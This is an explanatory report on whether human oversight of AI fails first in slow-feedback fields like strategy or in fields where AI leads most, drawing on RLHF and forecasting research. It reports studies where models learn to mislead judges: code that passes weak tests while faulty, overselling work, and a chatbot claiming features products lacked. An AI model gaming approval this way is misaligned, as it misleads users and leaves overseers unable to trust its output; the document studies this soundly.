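# Does oversight of AI fail first where feedback is slowest or where AI is strongest?

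## What does it mean for oversight to fail first in one field?

Overseeing an AI system means judging its output well enough to correct it, reject it or train the system to do better. People do this, sometimes with help from other AI systems, and how hard it is depends on the task. If an AI writes a program that sorts a list of names, a programmer can run it on a few thousand lists, check that each one comes out in order, and know within a second or so whether the program works. If the same AI advises a ministry on a twenty-year energy plan, including how many reactors to build, which gas plants to close and what to spend on the grid, officials can read and debate the plan but can't test it this way. By the time anyone learns whether its forecasts of demand were right, the money will have been spent and most of the officials will have retired.

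The ground truth for an answer or a piece of advice is the fact that settles whether it was right, and the feedback delay is the wait for that fact. One view is that people will lose the ability to supervise AI first on jobs like the energy plan, where the delay is longest. Another is that they will lose it first on jobs like programming and mathematics, because AI is furthest ahead of the people who judge it there.

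### How people supervise AI

Human judgement enters at nearly every stage of an AI system's life, from the choice of training data to audits of the finished system and supervision while it works (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, *AI alignment is a human problem*, 2026).

In training, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People score a model's answers or pick the better of two. Asking a person about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would say. They then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities in this process: whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried human rater approves of it, and whether the reward model predicts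 approval. Training directly targets only the reward model's prediction. If raters are too easily swayed by long or confident answers, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and training pushes the AI towards giving them.

Review before use is more familiar. An engineer reads a code change before it goes live, or an official reads a draft plan before the minister signs it. In monitoring, people or automated systems watch what an AI does in use and step in when something looks wrong. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising AI at hard tasks, pointed out that developers use the same kinds of models to score answers in training and to watch traffic after release. A blind spot in grading can therefore also appear in monitoring.

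All of this assumes that the judge can tell good work from bad. That assumption is in doubt once an AI outperforms its judges, and researchers call the resulting difficulty the scalable oversight problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. An older definition (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) concerns making good use of limited human oversight, so it addresses a shortage of the supervisors' time rather than their ability. The UK's AI Security Institute covers both when it describes the problem as rewarding the right behaviour when people can't judge it efficiently.

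The shortage of reviewers' time may become a problem sooner. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could understand almost any single action of an early powerful AI if they spent long enough on it. A reviewer could eventually work out whether one change to a large code base hides a vulnerability, but could not do so for every change an AI submits. Researchers have proposed remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

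### Where a grade comes from

A grade can come from inspection or from an outcome check. Inspection means examining the work before anyone knows its results, for example by reading the energy plan. An outcome check means looking at what happened afterwards or running a test that settles whether the work is correct, such as running the sorting program.

Inspection depends on the inspector's judgment. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who scored chatbot answers over three rounds treated density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. Raters' standards may also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) considers whether people rate an unchanged system more harshly after using better ones. If they do, a falling score could reflect a change in the raters' standards.

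Having an AI do the checking does not remove the difficulty. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared a model's accuracy as a judge on queries where it could repair a damaged answer unaided and on queries where it needed a user's feedback to do so. The model was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on the queries where it needed feedback, so an assistant like this is a weaker checker where it could not have done the work itself.

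Checking work step by step helps when each step has a right answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and code, and open-ended work by AI agents often has no right answers to check against.

A judge needs to know much less to check an outcome. The programmer only needs to know what a sorted list looks like, not how the sorting program works. So whether a field has quick outcome checks is a separate question from how far its human experts have fallen behind AI.

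*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks in a similar way. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, though it may still be easy to judge. For example, most people can say whether a photograph shows a bus without being able to write down the rule they used. The problem is with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

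### A definition that someone could test

Oversight has failed in a field when overseers' grades no longer separate good work from bad in time to act on the difference. To test for this, a researcher collects pieces of AI work whose quality will later become known and has overseers grade them under ordinary conditions and deadlines. The researcher then compares the share of good pieces the overseers approved with the share of bad pieces they approved (the false-positive rate). If the two shares are equal, the grades carry no information about quality.

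A reviewer's accuracy can look respectable even when the reviewer can't tell sound work from flawed work. Suppose 80 of 100 reports are sound and 20 are flawed, and a reviewer approves nine in ten of each. The reviewer has judged 74 reports correctly. But 72 of the 90 approved reports are sound, or 80 per cent, which is the same share as in the original pile and no better than picking reports at random.

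Wen and colleagues ran a test of this type, comparing how well people judged the same model's output before and after RLHF. The judges had three minutes to assess an answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to assess a program. Their error rate on programs rose from 31.3 per cent before RLHF to 45.7 per cent after it. On one version of the story task, their error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance, and their false-positive rate rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent.

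Those effect sizes are unreliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that the reward model for the story task was never given the story. The AI in training was given extracts so short that in roughly 86 to 88 per cent of cases they did not contain enough information to answer the question. When the researchers repaired one version of the experiment and switched to a newer model, training raised the AI's accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the misleading pattern disappeared. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment remains a good template for measuring oversight failure.

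A test like this needs someone who knows the right answers. Bowman and colleagues use "sandwiching", an idea they took from Ajeya Cotra. They pick a task on which the AI knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and the experts mark the results only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on both good research and debunked claims. A first trial used multiple-choice questions with an answer key instead of live experts. People chatting with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

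Sandwiching works only while there are experts who outperform the model. Leike expects that eventually no human will be able to supply better labels. In mathematics this would happen because AI had overtaken the experts, whereas in long-range strategy reliable experts may never have existed.

### Why grades stop working

That difference between mathematics and strategy affects what "fail" means, because in some fields grades were never reliable, even for human work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith lists philosophy, futurism and some political debate among the subjects where people can't rely on experiments or formal proof and have to just think about the problem. Carlsmith thinks humanity's record of consensus and clear progress is much weaker in these subjects than in the sciences or mathematics. Overseers in such a field were already bad at grading before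 AI started producing work in it, and its arrival doesn't make them worse.

In other fields, people could grade human work well enough but can't grade AI work as well. Bowkis and colleagues expect this in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Mistakes are even harder to catch when AI systems oversell their work and play down its problems, which Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes as happening mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

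An accurate grade can also be useless because it comes too late. An auditor may need a month to vet a change to a payment system and reach the right verdict, but if the change went live after an hour, the verdict can only help repair any damage. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* calls this a latency problem and distinguishes it from low throughput, where a fixed budget buys too few grades. Hiring more auditors raises throughput but may not reduce latency.

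A fair way to date the failure of oversight in a field is to ask when people begin to rely on AI work that they cannot grade in time. If "failure" covered every field where nobody could ever grade anybody, strategy would come first by definition, regardless of AI. Negligence is a separate matter. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it actually carries out, and a company that skips reviews to save money still has the capacity.

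### Five ways ground truth can fall short

"Slow feedback" is a loose name for several different troubles with ground truth.

- *It comes late.* The energy plan contains a forecast of electricity demand in twenty years. The forecast has a perfectly good answer, and nobody can have it yet.
- *It is noisy.* An investor follows an AI's share tips for a year and beats the market. Luck could have done the same, and one year of results cannot tell the two apart.
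- *Nobody observes it, because nobody tried the alternative.* If the ministry builds the reactors, everyone will eventually see the electricity bills. No one will see the bills under the plan that the ministry turned down.
- *It lacks an agreed standard.* Leike gives the example of asking which of two chatbot replies is less offensive. Two careful people can read the same replies, agree on every fact about them and still disagree.
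- *It is unsafe to obtain.* One way to learn whether an AI agent's long series of actions would injure someone is to let the agent carry them out, and Leike would rather not. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about advanced AI in general: a developer cannot release a system where it could do serious damage just to find out whether it will. Researchers measure proxies instead, such as scores on honesty tests, and then have to judge how much a proxy reveals about the real thing.

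Waiting solves the problem of late feedback and, with enough repetitions, noisy feedback. But it can't show how an untried alternative would have turned out or make people agree on a standard for judging the result. The energy plan has all four problems.

### What each view predicts

AI's ability is uneven. Coey observes in *On Jaggedness* that every model so far makes basic mistakes on some tasks, even as the best performance keeps improving. AI's lead in a field, meaning the gap between its ability and that of the people who judge it, therefore varies, and oversight can fail in one field years before it fails in another. For example, a mathematician may be unable to follow a model's proof but still catch a silly error in a travel plan it wrote.

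On the slow-feedback view, people judge well where events correct them quickly, and developers can train AI well on whatever they can measure quickly. Where ground truth comes late or never, raters and training can rely only on appearances. Oversight therefore fails first in strategy, policy and long-range forecasting, even if AI is no better at them than people are. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is an early source for this view. In its example, an AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the society he wants.

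On the capability-lead view, oversight fails first where AI's lead over people is largest. People can inspect only what they can more or less follow, so they are less likely to catch bad work as that lead grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models the probability of successful oversight as a function of the capability gap between the overseer and the system being overseen. On this view, oversight of strategy is safe for now, since an AI's strategic advice still resembles advice that human critics know how to challenge.

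| Field | Slow-feedback view | Capability-lead view |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Oversight lasts longest, because a proof is right or wrong and people can check it now | Oversight fails early, as proofs outrun the mathematicians who judge them |
| Software | Oversight lasts wherever tests settle the matter, and weakens for flaws that surface years later | Oversight fails early, as reviewers lose track of the code and tests catch only what someone thought to test |
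| Short-range forecasting | Oversight lasts however good the AI becomes, because scores arrive within weeks | Oversight lasts while AI and the best human forecasters are close, and fails if AI pulls away |
| National strategy | Oversight fails first, possibly from the first day of use | Oversight lasts until AI clearly surpasses human strategists |

Mathematics and national strategy best distinguish the two views, which predict opposite orders of failure for them. If AI moves far beyond the best mathematicians and people can still sort its good proofs from its bad ones, that would be strong evidence against the capability-lead view. If officials reliably catch bad strategic advice from an AI about as able as their own staff, that would be strong evidence against the slow-feedback view. Results from software are harder to interpret, because a program can pass every test today and still contain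 a design mistake that proves very expensive in ten years. Short-range forecasting is a useful comparison for long-range forecasting because both draw on much the same skills, so the feedback delay changes while AI's lead stays roughly the same.

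## How well can anyone grade human forecasters and strategists?

Ministries judged twenty-year plans long before AI could write them, and the slow-feedback view assumes they judged them badly. Researchers have tested human experts' forecasts since the 1980s, so we can check part of that assumption.

### When experience makes an expert

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had long documented errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied how fire commanders and other professionals make good decisions quickly. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed on two requirements. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably predict what happens next, and the expert needs a chance to learn those cues through long practice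 with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could spot a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found a set of cues, several of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock picking fails the first condition, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, the price would already have gone up. An experienced fire commander can fail the second in a skyscraper fire unlike any they have seen.

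Experts can't tell from their own confidence whether they meet these conditions. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. An official who trusts whichever adviser sounds surest could therefore be choosing almost at random.

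Skill at one task may also not carry over to a similar one. Kahneman and Klein observe that finance professionals and intelligence analysts often get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but that feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". An analyst who is usually right about the next month may therefore be just as confident about the next decade.

Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and timely, and wicked if the feedback is missing or biased. In a passage that Didau quotes, Hogarth contrasts a meteorologist, who soon learns whether a forecast was right, with an emergency physician, who usually sees only a patient's short-term response. Kahneman and Klein retell a worse case, in which an early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients were about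 to develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues without washing in between. The physician was infecting the patients, and each new case seemed to confirm the hunch. Similarly, a minister who warns of a fuel shortage can seem to have been right when the warning itself caused the shortage by setting off panic buying.

Kahneman and Klein describe long-term political forecasting as a "zero-validity" environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable and no amount of experience helps. Testing that claim requires a way to score forecasts.

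### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an analyst gives a government an 80 per cent chance of surviving the year and it survives, the analyst scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it falls, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and anyone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. An analyst who believes 80 per cent can expect to average 0.16 by saying so, and 0.20 by claiming to be certain. Researchers score AI forecasters in the same way.

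A Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out in *Judging political judgment* that a good score is much easier to get when forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it hardly changes, than in St Louis. One remedy is to compare forecasters with a rule that always gives the base rate (how often such events happen). If one government in ten falls each year, answering 10 per cent every time earns an average score of 0.09.

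Two things then separate a forecaster from that rule. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't, and it lowers the score. Calibration error measures how far the probabilities stray from the actual frequencies, as when only half of the events someone calls 80 per cent likely occur, and it raises the score. In symbols:

Brier score = base-rate error + calibration error − discrimination

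A forecaster who always gives the base rate has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so their forecasts would not help an official who wants to know which of ten governments is about to fall.

### What *Expert Political Judgment* found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported the best-known test of political experts in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, puts the number at 82,361, probably because most questions asked for three separate probabilities.

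A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a governing party losing its majority, keeping it or strengthening it. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and they averaged twelve years' experience. They answered questions about countries both inside and outside their specialism. Short-term forecasts covered one or two years ahead, and most long-term ones covered three to five.

The experts did poorly. About 15 per cent of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 per cent of those they considered certain did not. Collins, summarising the results in *Expert Political judgment*, writes that they beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates but only just beat a strategy of giving every outcome a one-third chance. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and simple algorithms outperformed them.

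Tetlock and Gardner explain in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* that the dart-throwing chimpanzee, to which expert forecasters are often compared, was a metaphor for a baseline. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) state in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the book did not show that experts forecast no better than chimps, although people often sum up the findings that way.

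The scores that explain the exaggeration appear in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. On short-term questions, the experts' discrimination was 0.027 and their calibration error 0.023, so by the formula above they beat the base rate by only 0.004. On long-term questions, discrimination fell to 0.021 and calibration error rose to 0.026, which left them 0.005 worse than the base rate. The experts could still tell likelier outcomes from less likely ones, which random guessing can't do, but their overconfidence more than cancelled that advantage.

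The averages also hide differences between experts. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, from foxes, who drew on many smaller ideas and changed their minds more readily. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19 per cent for hedgehogs. How experts reasoned was a better guide to their accuracy than their credentials were.

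Kahneman and Klein drew a harsher conclusion from the same book, taking the experts' failure to outdo newspaper readers as a sign that long-term political forecasting "is simply impossible". But the book included only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the twenty-five-year ones, because the rest had not yet come due.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Tetlock had asked some participants to forecast further ahead, over 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen did so in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts after the last outcomes were known in 2022. Both groups forecast which countries would openly become nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change through war, negotiation or secession.

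The researchers counted people as experts if they had worked professionally on the topic. By that standard there were four proliferation experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997, plus nine border experts in 1997. Everyone spent roughly a minute on each country.

Over 25 years, 12 per cent of the listed possible proliferators declared themselves nuclear powers, and 23 per cent of the border questions ended in a change. The table compares average Brier scores with those from always forecasting the base rate. That rule has an unfair advantage because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known those base rates.

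| Horizon | Proliferation: base-rate rule | Proliferation: non-experts | Proliferation: experts | Borders: base-rate rule | Borders: non-experts | Borders: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three horizons, proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. Most of the experts' advantage came from discrimination. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the cases where a country went nuclear and 9 per cent to the cases where it didn't, compared with 52 and 13 per cent for non-experts. When experts put the chance above half, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for non-experts.

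Border experts had no such advantage. They averaged 0.097, slightly worse than the non-experts' 0.092, though the difference was too small to be meaningful. Error also grew 2.5 times faster on borders than on proliferation as forecasts extended further ahead. Border forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base-rate rule's at five years, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years. Proliferation experts' error was still only half the rule's at 25 years.

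Tetlock and colleagues think the difference may come from the underlying science. Building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while the causes of secession are much less well understood. They suggest that the answers to a few questions might reproduce most of the experts' forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions, military strikes or aid could make it stop.

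This fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition but does not fit the second well, because no one in 1997 had practised 25-year proliferation forecasts and learned from the results. The experts must have relied on knowledge gained in other ways, such as by watching particular weapons programmes. So people can have some long-range skill without long-range feedback if they understand what drives the outcome.

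The researchers acknowledge that four experts in one year and eleven in another are too few to settle much. They also list a crude measure of expertise, a rushed schedule and a flawed probability scale. The scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, so forecasters had to round a 3 per cent risk down to zero, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. The researchers deliberately asked about things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they accept that sceptics can attribute the good results to easy questions in a calm period. The 12 per cent base rate comes from only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and the scoring counted the last two twice because both groups had judged them. Still, the experts kept their advantage when the researchers treated only the actual cases of proliferation as hard questions.

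Even with a larger sample of forecasters, a single event could reverse a ranking, because history runs only once. In 1997 proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and non-experts at 13 per cent. No war came, so the experts scored better. If one had, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better), even if the true risk had been tiny. For the century to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40 and 42 per cent. An official who knew which group had the better record would still have no reason to prefer either number.

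### Why most old forecasts have no score

Even a weak study like this one is rare. Open Philanthropy looked for old forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to grade. In 1964, for example, someone predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate they had to be. Others were precise, but the records needed to check them were missing or inconsistent. Someone predicted in 1967 how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, but the two sources that later researchers found gave substantially different figures.

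Most of these forecasters gave no probabilities, and words are a poor substitute. When President Kennedy asked the US military about a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that it had a "fair chance". The official who wrote those words later said they meant odds of three to one against. Kennedy didn't know this, so he could hardly have graded the advice properly.

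Other gaps make it hard to compare forecasters even when the facts are available. The exercises usually had no simple baseline, so nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had taken any skill. Few made forecasters compete on the same questions, and even for the most prominent exercises, Open Philanthropy found no sign that the organisers had later checked the forecasts. That gave forecasters little reason to try hard. The studies also weren't designed to show why some methods did better than others, or whether the results would apply to other kinds of decisions.

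Scoring old forecasts can go wrong too. A study commissioned by Open Philanthropy treated each of more than 400 forecasts as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecast from 1975 described the large antennas that would be in use for deep-space communication in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas already existed in 1972.

Open Philanthropy admits that its staff usually state their forecasts imprecisely, because the factors that matter most to a grant are hard to define. Staff could write questions that are easier to score, but the answers might tell them less about whether the grant was a good idea.

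### Short-range intelligence forecasts

Kahneman and Klein cite a review that listed intelligence analysts among the professions in which experienced people performed poorly, but Canadian data suggest otherwise. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from six years of reports by 15 government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. Outside experts coded whether each event had happened. About 94 per cent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent, and the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.074, against 0.240 for always giving the base rate. If anything, the analysts were too cautious, giving probabilities of 75 per cent that should have been closer to 90.

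The 0.240 benchmark makes the analysts look slightly better than they are, because the base rate depends partly on how they phrase their forecasts. If they forecast that a president will not win and the president loses, that counts as an event. A safe prediction that nothing will change can therefore count as a correctly predicted event.

The main reason for caution is that the Canadian forecasts were short-term. Tetlock and Mellers note that 59 per cent looked less than six months ahead and 96 per cent less than a year, whereas the experts in *Expert Political Judgment* did worst on long-term questions, often five years out or more. The Canadian analysts also had to defend their judgements to their managers, while Tetlock's experts were anonymous. The best teams in a large US forecasting tournament with similar horizons got similar Brier scores, which suggests that the short horizons explain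 at least part of the Canadian success.

Even over a single year, delay affects some forecasters more than others. Open Philanthropy reports that in the same tournament, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance when a question had roughly a year to run. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, did much better than chance at that point and were about as accurate as they were with four months to go.

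Later work supports the short-range result. Mandel and Barnes (*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, 2017) studied another 3,622 forecasts and again found good calibration and discrimination in the 2,013 they could code. Yet Mandel and Irwin (*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, 2021) report that most intelligence organisations don't track their own accuracy, even though they could check forecasts against outcomes fairly well within a year.

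### What an overseer of strategy starts with

A longer wait doesn't always mean a worse forecast. A common measure is the share of variation in outcomes that the forecasts accounted for. The Canadian analysts reached 76 per cent over horizons that rarely exceeded a year. The experts in *Expert Political Judgment* reached about 16 per cent on short-term questions and 13 per cent on longer ones. But the proliferation experts reached about 59 per cent over horizons of 5 to 25 years, and the border experts about 26 per cent. The questions differed too much in difficulty for a strict comparison, but some 25-year questions seem to be easier than some two-year ones, and the slow-feedback view should account for that.

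How much an official could learn by inspecting forecasts in 1997 depended on the subject, even though forecasts about proliferation and borders both took 25 years to check. An official with two conflicting proliferation forecasts could have asked which one took account of weapons programmes, threats and alliances, and would probably have chosen better than chance. With two conflicting forecasts about borders, even asking which author was the specialist wouldn't have helped.

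Strategic advice is harder still to grade, and these studies provide little direct evidence about it. *Expert Political Judgment* mostly covers forecasts of what would happen, rather than what a given policy would cause. Mandel and Barnes found 3,881 judgements in the Canadian reports. The 15 per cent that were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely") are the closest to advice, but the researchers left them out of the scoring.

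If electricity demand changes slowly and for reasons that engineers and economists understand, officials at the ministry with the energy plan may therefore be able to catch a bad demand forecast by inspection, whether a person or an AI made it. But they have probably never had a scored record of whether their own planners recommend the right number of reactors, so they will have no proven way of grading an AI that makes that recommendation instead.

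## Why might slow feedback defeat oversight before AI is far ahead?

Governments have long muddled through with planners whose advice they couldn't properly grade. On the slow-feedback view, an AI adviser makes their position worse even if it plans no better than the officials who read its work, because developers train it on people's approval. The argument has five premises:

1. If nobody will learn how a piece of advice turned out until it is too late to act, any grade it gets in time has to come from inspection.
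2. People who inspect strategic advice reward plausibility, and plausible advice isn't always sound.
3. Training an AI on those grades makes its advice more plausible faster than it makes it more sound.
4. The errors that survive training gather where the judges don't look.
5. No later event exposes those errors soon enough for anyone to retrain the AI or change the decision.

If all five hold, the plans that officials approve will end up no sounder than the ones they reject.

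The first premise is nearly true by definition. The second holds more for some subjects than others. In Tetlock's 25-year study, specialists did better than non-specialists at forecasting nuclear proliferation, but no better on border changes. The fourth more or less follows from the third, since judges can penalise only the errors they notice. The fifth sets strategy apart. A program can also look better than it is, but it will often soon crash or fail a test.

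The argument depends most on its third premise, because without it an AI's plan would be only as hard to grade as a human planner's.

An AI can learn to please its judges without being more capable than they are. A student can learn what an examiner likes without knowing the subject better than the examiner, and an AI in training gets far more attempts than a student. The AI also doesn't have to intend any deception, since training strengthens whatever habits raters reward.

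A small calculation shows how much harm could follow from the third premise. Suppose the grade for a draft plan is its soundness plus its polish, both follow a bell curve, and polish has twice the standard deviation of soundness. If training favours the drafts with the highest grades, the share of the improvement in grades that comes from soundness is (1 + 2r) / (5 + 4r), where r is the correlation between soundness and polish. If the two are unrelated, the share is one fifth, so the plans still get better, but by much less than their grades do. Soundness falls only if r is below −0.5, meaning that what pleases the judges comes largely at the expense of good advice. The result therefore depends heavily on whether judges give candid advice lower grades.

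### Persuading Bob and helping Bob

The main source for this argument is Christiano's 2019 essay, which uses the example of influencing Bob's vote. A campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can also build a model that predicts what Bob will do, then search for whatever would win his vote. These methods suit any goal that people can measure over a short period. But helping Bob decide for himself requires understanding why one choice would turn out better than another.

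Christiano draws the same contrast between persuading people and helping them work out what is true, and between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Goals that are easy to measure have always been easier to pursue, and he expects machine learning to widen the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies. One of his predictions, which is close to the case of strategic advice, is that investors who want to use their profits to change the world will end up surrounded by advisers "who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact".

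Christiano expects people to cope for a while by spotting bad proxies and improving them. In his story, this stops working when the system becomes too complex for human reasoning, which depends on AI having pulled ahead. The essay therefore supports the claim that approval and truth can diverge early, but its account of catastrophe also relies on something like the capability-lead view. The essay describes what failure would look like if it came, but Christiano wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that people would do well enough to avoid catastrophe.

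About two years later, the AI researcher Richard Ngo challenged the link between slow feedback and bad goals. Developers can't wait years for each training signal, so Ngo expected them to train AI on short tasks and then apply it to long ones. People in a new job can similarly follow a vague instruction without first seeing years of results. An AI that had learned to follow instructions would have no special bias towards what is easy to measure.

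Christiano replied that even if the AI understands what it is doing, its developers don't, so they still have to choose between AI systems by trial and error. One system might follow the spirit of its instructions, while another does whatever the person instructing it would rate highly. If both get good ratings, the developers can't use the ratings to tell which one they have.

Ngo also pointed out that training needs a lot of feedback that is easy to collect, whereas society can study a finished AI much more carefully. Thousands of researchers might spend years studying the effects of a powerful system that had no practice at fooling them. Christiano accepted the distinction but expected the gap to be small, because developers would look for training methods that also did well on the careful evaluations. For instance, he thought they could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples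 of one-year plans.

To show what would still be missing, he imagined developers who care about people's verdicts after a century, but who train an AI on verdicts after a week and check it against verdicts after a year. He saw a significant chance that such an AI would do well for the year but not indefinitely. The ministry could use a year's results to catch a bad forecast of next winter's demand, but it would learn little from them about whether it had ordered the right number of reactors.

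The two didn't settle the matter. Christiano called it an open empirical question how far good behaviour on short tasks carries over to long ones. He had argued against pessimists that the chance of a good result, if people really tried, was at least 25 or 50 per cent, and against optimists that it was at most 50 or 75 per cent.

### When the grader can't see the answer

The experiment by Wen and colleagues was an early test of the third premise with human judges. After training, the judges' approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on two versions of the story task and by 14.3 points on the programming task, while correctness hardly changed.

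The programming task also illustrates the fourth premise. People checking a program wrote only two or three simple tests on average, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the AI for passing the two easiest tests in the set. The AI then produced faulty programs that passed every test the judges wrote. Its code also became more tangled, which made it harder to check by reading. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, yet the share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. When the researchers rewarded full correctness instead, the AI improved and misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the grading caused the problem.

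The flaws that Chandna and colleagues found apply here too. The AI received roughly a third of the programming problems with the ends cut off, and a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged it to write dense code.

Their repaired version of the story task is more informative about the slow-feedback argument. Training raised accuracy sharply once the AI and the reward model could both see the story, so training on approval can work well when the grader has the relevant facts. When the researchers kept the newer model but removed most of the story, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. An official grading a twenty-year forecast, much like a reward model without the story, lacks the fact that would settle the question. This result suggests that training on the official's approval would do little to improve the forecasts, but it does not suggest that it would make them worse.

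Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, came closer to testing delay itself. They trained two versions of a small shopping chatbot, using an AI as the rater. One version learned from ratings made at the end of each conversation, and the other from ratings made after the AI rater had seen a simulation of how the purchase turned out. Then 200 people used the chatbots to shop for products that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the specifications. The shoppers rated the chatbot when they made their decision, and again after those who had bought something learned whether it met the requirement.

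| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Shoppers' rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shopper who bought nothing scored zero for benefit, so people advised by the first chatbot would on average have done better to buy nothing. Their immediate ratings did not reflect this. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between those ratings and the benefit shoppers received, though they did find one for the other chatbot. This is very close to this report's definition of oversight failure, and it happened with an 8-billion-parameter model that was not superhuman.

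In the simulations, as training on immediate ratings went on, shoppers grew more satisfied with the chatbot but benefited less from its advice. Candid advice received lower ratings, and the chatbot learned to claim features that products lacked and to play down their faults.

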